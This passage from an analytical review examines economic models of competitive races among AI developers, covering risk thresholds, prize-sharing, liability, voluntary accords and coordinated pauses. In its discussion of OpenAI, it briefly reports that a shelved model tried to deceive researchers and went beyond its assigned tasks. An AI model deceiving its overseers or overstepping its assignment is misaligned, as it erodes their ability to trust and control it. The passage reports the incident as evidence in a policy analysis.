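High decisiveness makes this condition hard to meet. Suppose the risk rises in proportion to looseness. In the safest equilibrium, the odds of catastrophe (its probability divided by the probability of survival) are then απ(N − 1)/(N(N + π)). If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, this gives the following risks, provided the technology can be that dangerous at its loosest:

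| Decisiveness | 1 developer | 2 developers | 3 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 3 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| α = 30 | 0% | 42% | 39% | 21% |

Here, adding a second developer creates all the danger and further rivals reduce it, but this result depends on the size of the prize. The odds of catastrophe are απ/(2(2 + π)) with two developers and 2απ/(3(3 + π)) with three. The odds are higher with two only when 3(3 + π) > 4(2 + π), or π < 1, which means the prize is worth less than the loss from catastrophe. With π = 2 and α = 1, the risk is 20 per cent with two developers, 21 per cent with three and 20 per cent with four. As π grows, the odds approach α(N − 1)/N, which is also Tullock's dissipation rate and rises with every new rival.

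Polborn considers π < 1 a mild assumption. At π = 1, a developer would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between the prize and catastrophe, and he thinks almost everyone would refuse that bet. This seems right for a company whose owners would live comfortably after losing, but it is less obvious for a government that regards a rival's victory as close to its own destruction. In the terms of *Racing to the precipice*, π is e/(1 − e), where e is enmity, so π < 1 means enmity below one half, and an enmity of 1 makes π infinite.

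However, it is always also an equilibrium for every developer to choose the loosest possible restrictions, because none can lower the risk alone. The result about numbers concerns the safest equilibrium, and Polborn relies on the argument that developers would settle on it.

### More firms and a fixed pool of resources

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors used a different model and reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of more rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". If the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

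They also identify a critical number of firms beyond which achieving AGI has negative expected value for the firm that achieves it, yet all of them keep racing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent whoever builds it. Building AGI is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival will otherwise build it, holding back is worth −0.3 × 300 = −90, so the firm is better off building it first.

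A worse catastrophe would not change that choice. With a loss of 3,000 instead of 300, the two figures become −830 and −900, still 70 apart. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result in a model of when to deploy. The risk enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the comparison, so it deters nobody. It cancels only if it is the same whoever wins. A firm that could build a much safer AGI than its rivals could would have an additional reason to race, and a firm that could win only by being more reckless would have a reason not to.

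Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that with few firms, extra resources can make AI safer because developers can work on both safety and new capabilities. She suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, whereas the usual proposal is to restrict everyone's computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that two other measures can help in some circumstances. If one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A public project that puts safety first can also lead private firms to be more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since a common rule relieves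 the pressure to keep up.

### Why the models disagree about the number of rivals

The models disagree largely about who bears the harm when a developer cuts safety. In *Racing to the precipice*, with no information, an extra team leaves the gain from a cut unchanged at se/µ. The expected harm to the team falls, because its shortcuts matter only if it wins, and it wins less often. In Polborn's 2025 model, developers face the full danger of crossing the threshold whether or not they would have won. Additional rivals mainly reduce the gain from a cut, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide the winner. The 2026 model returns to a race to be first and compares industries with the same total resources.

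If the first very powerful AI ends the competition, the case for fewer rivals is fairly strong. If several developers have comparable systems in use at once, as they do now, and any of these systems could cause a catastrophe, Polborn's earlier model fits better. But it assumes the same threshold for every developer, so if one system is safe, all equally restricted systems are safe too. If each developer's risk were separate, then at the levels in the table for α = 3, two developers would have a combined risk of 13 per cent and ten would have 23 per cent. This is only a rough check, because developers might choose differently under separate risks, but it makes the claim that more rivals are safer shakier than the claim that two are more dangerous than one.

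Competition can also make developers wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or may hold off to free-ride on what a rival learns from its experiments. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are more similar.

Most of these models also treat safety only as a handicap, although customers pay for products that work reliably. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in safety, because safety is hard to separate from quality. It also argues that AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes. If so, a developer's good record on everyday failures is weak evidence about the risk these models describe.

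OpenAI's conduct is evidence both for and against the idea that competition erodes safety. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is how Polborn's developers reason. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully and keep its own safeguards more protective. The Decoder noted reports from the same period that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. On the other side, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August 2026 and accepted monitoring that needs roughly 20 per cent more computing power (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). In September it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its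 head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). No common rule forced it to, but the industry was under growing pressure and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The decision was also partly about product quality. The model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), and customers would not want that either. OpenAI also still had a new model to sell, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

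## Which remedies slow a race

A remedy has to act on whatever makes developers hurry. If they hurry because the winner takes a large prize, shrinking or sharing it should slow them, but if they hurry because most of the danger they create falls on others, making them bear that danger should work better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) combines both causes in one model and estimates how much each contributes.

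### A contest over arrival dates

Gan follows AI labs through a takeoff period, which begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share brings forward its arrival date T, but in the main calibration it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. A lab's chance of winning is

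e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of the same term for every lab).

Tullock's formula depends on the ratio between rivals' efforts, whereas this one depends on the difference between their arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how decisive a lead is. With the value Gan uses, 0.075, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, whether the race lasts two years or ten.

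Suppose one of three equal labs considers arriving a month later. Half of its expected earnings come from its chance of winning the prize, and half from business it keeps whoever wins.

1. Waiting a month for its earnings costs it 0.25 per cent of their value, which is the discount rate.
2. The delay lowers its chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent, a fall of one-twentieth. Since the prize is half of its expected earnings, this costs another 2.5 per cent.
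3. Let V be the proportion by which a month's delay at all three labs would raise the chance of survival. One lab is only a third of the danger, so its own delay raises that chance by V/3.
4. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, or V is at least 8.25 per cent.

A common rule delays all three labs at once, so no lab's odds of winning change. Because the whole of V also counts, the rule's threshold is just the discount rate of 0.25 per cent. A racing lab's threshold is 8.25 per cent, 33 times as high. The hazard externality accounts for 0.50 percentage points of the difference, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives discounting three times its proper weight. The contest accounts for the other 7.5 points. For N labs the threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's total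 value.

### What the calibration shows

Gan calculates what happens under each combination of the two causes. (The 37 months in the second row follow from the model's formula for arrival dates.)

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest but no hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
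| Hazard externality but no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule's 0.06 per cent is less extreme than it looks because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By the end of the 69 months, this share is more than three times the computing power that racing labs use for research at the start. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47 per cent.

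In Gan's model, delay makes AI safer because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that learning, a slower takeoff would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. The common rule is best for the labs as a group, but Gan leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and what customers would gain from earlier AI.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the racing labs' research share at 50 per cent and then chose κ to produce it. The 7.5 points attributed to the contest are therefore what remains after subtracting the effects of discounting and the hazard externality.

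The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives triple weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

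If AI is less dangerous, the contest for the prize explains less of the race. When the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 or 20 per cent of the gap, depending on the order. If that risk is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed.

### Restraint by one lab or by all

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a reduction only 27 per cent as large as when the same limit binds all three. Milder restraint by one lab is about as ineffective relative to a common rule. If one lab cuts its research to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do.

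When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may even speed up. The slowdown makes them more likely to win. If the prize makes up most of their value, they then have less left to gain from hurrying and ease off, but if the prize is small, a head start is worth more to them than before. The threshold is a prize worth three times the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins when there are three labs, and eight times when there are four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that one firm's commitment can slow its competitors therefore depends on the size of the prize.

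A voluntary promise by every lab to slow down needs somebody to detect and punish breaches. At the common rule's pace, V is far below 8.25 per cent, so each lab would gain by speeding up again even if its rivals kept their word. Rivals that agree to slow down may also face antitrust questions, although Gan argues that a limit on research differs from an agreement on prices or output.

### Sharing the prize

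Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which enmity e measures how bad a rival's success is for a firm. The winner donates a share τ of its prize. The firms rate the donation by a number d, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). They then behave as if their enmity were

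e(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd).

In the earlier example of two firms that know nobody's capability, with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. If d = 0.5, a pledge that the winner will give away 40 per cent of the prize lowers effective enmity to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, just enough for both firms to choose complete safety. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.5. Firms gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, the risk is 70 per cent and the pledge has to be 82 per cent, but each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.06 to 0.45.

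Getting firms to sign is easier than enforcing the pledge. The clause can be written to take effect only once all of them have joined, but a firm that wins such a race might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The choice of beneficiaries also matters, because if firms regard the donations as no better than a disaster, d is 1 and the pledge has no effect.

In Gan's model, dividing half of the prize equally among the labs would halve π and reduce the risk from 75 to about 49 per cent. Halving κ has the same effect, because only the product of κ and π enters the threshold. A lower κ means a smaller first-mover advantage, for example because customers can easily switch to a later and better model. Rules that protect customers' ability to switch could therefore slow a race without directly changing anyone's profits.

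Reducing the first-mover advantage does not always help. When firms hold back to learn from a rival's experiments, as they sometimes do in Choi and colleagues' model, a smaller reward for going first would probably make them wait longer, and so would making the first firm liable for accidents.

### Making labs bear the risk

Liability addresses the hazard externality. If each lab had to count all the danger its own research adds, its threshold would fall from 8.25 to 2.75 per cent and the risk would fall to 33 per cent, a larger improvement than halving the prize would bring. Ordinary liability could not achieve this, because nobody can collect damages from a company that the catastrophe has destroyed. It can deter accidents that a developer would survive. For larger accidents, a government would have to make developers pay beforehand, for instance through compulsory insurance.

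Publishing every research finding at once would, in theory, remove both causes. All labs would then share the same frontier, so none could get ahead. If one of three labs does extra research that brings everyone's arrival forward by a third of a month, it gains a third of 0.25 per cent, and the chance of survival falls by V/3. The thirds cancel, so the lab stops at V = 0.25 per cent, as it would under a common rule. Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous in a different case, where teams learn how capable their rivals are without gaining those capabilities.

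In practice, publication would fall short of this. A delay before publishing gives the lab a head start, research kept private brings back the incentive to race, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. A lab that published alone would also lose its lead to competitors that kept their own work secret, so publication needs a rule that binds everyone.

### Safety audits without a speed limit

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent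 board committee oversee the results.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text supports "police yourselves" better than "press ahead." According to Gan, who quotes from it, the text contains no penalties and does not mention how fast labs should develop. It does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

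Audits might lead labs to put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The same safety effort under a common rule would leave a risk of 4 per cent. Part of the gain disappears because labs that feel safer race harder, raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, so that labs learned a quarter more per month, the risk would be 63 per cent at the old speed but 66 per cent after labs sped up. So in this model the accord can make a race less dangerous, but it does not slow the race. Writing the four steps into law would not change that unless the law also limited speed.

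### When rivals would stop if others did

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked if he would call for a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin*. Unlike Gan, they argue that when the risk is high enough, the problem is coordination, because each firm wants to stop provided the other does.

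In their model, two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. While either continues, disaster arrives at a rate λ. In the simplest version, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. If λ is below α, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the opposite case with λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a discount rate of 0.1. Their formulas give these values to a firm, as multiples of its current profit:

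| Outcome | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Only the rival stops | 1.67 |
| Both race for ever | 1.18 |
| Only the firm itself stops | 0.74 |

A firm does best to match its rival, whether the rival stops or races. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, neither races beyond the point where λ exceeds α, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

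When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the average delay is too long, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, though stopping together remains one too. The limit in this example is high, at 15 times the average time until disaster, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

Trust matters because a rival might never stop, whatever it sees. A firm can try to end the race by stopping first and hoping its rival follows. Faster detection helps, because a rival that is willing to stop will do so sooner. Alternatively, both firms can agree to stop at the same moment, but each is then tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster detection strengthens this temptation by shortening the wait.

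The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose each firm sees an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop, and measure delays in multiples of the average time until disaster. If news takes longer than 2.3 on average, the two firms can still stop together. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the firms can again avoid disaster. With these numbers, faster detection can do harm only when the chance is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range it only helps, and below it no firm stops unless detection is very fast.

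The Davos remarks do not show which diagnosis is right, because a lab in Gan's model would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. The two models differ on whether the lab would keep to the pause without enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful answer also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If existing systems stay dangerous, a firm weighs only the extra risk from going further, and even a severe risk will not stop it unless that risk is growing.

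*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can vary their speed instead of stopping for good. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and there is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is a constant λ, lasting restraint is impossible when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), and racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium when λ is above (1 − g)α. Between these limits, both restraint and racing are possible equilibria. With α = 2 and β = 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the limits from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. In Gan's model, faster safety progress makes labs race harder, so whether safety research also slows the race depends on which model is correct.

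Secrecy about unreleased models weakens restraint between those two limits, because a firm can sprint in private and build a lead before its rival sees anything. With λ = 0.75, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, restraint survives only if the hidden sprint could raise the firm's profit by no more than about 30 per cent before the rival's response reaches the market. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, track their internal progress. The external auditors in the White House accord could do this, but the accord does not require them to publish what they find.
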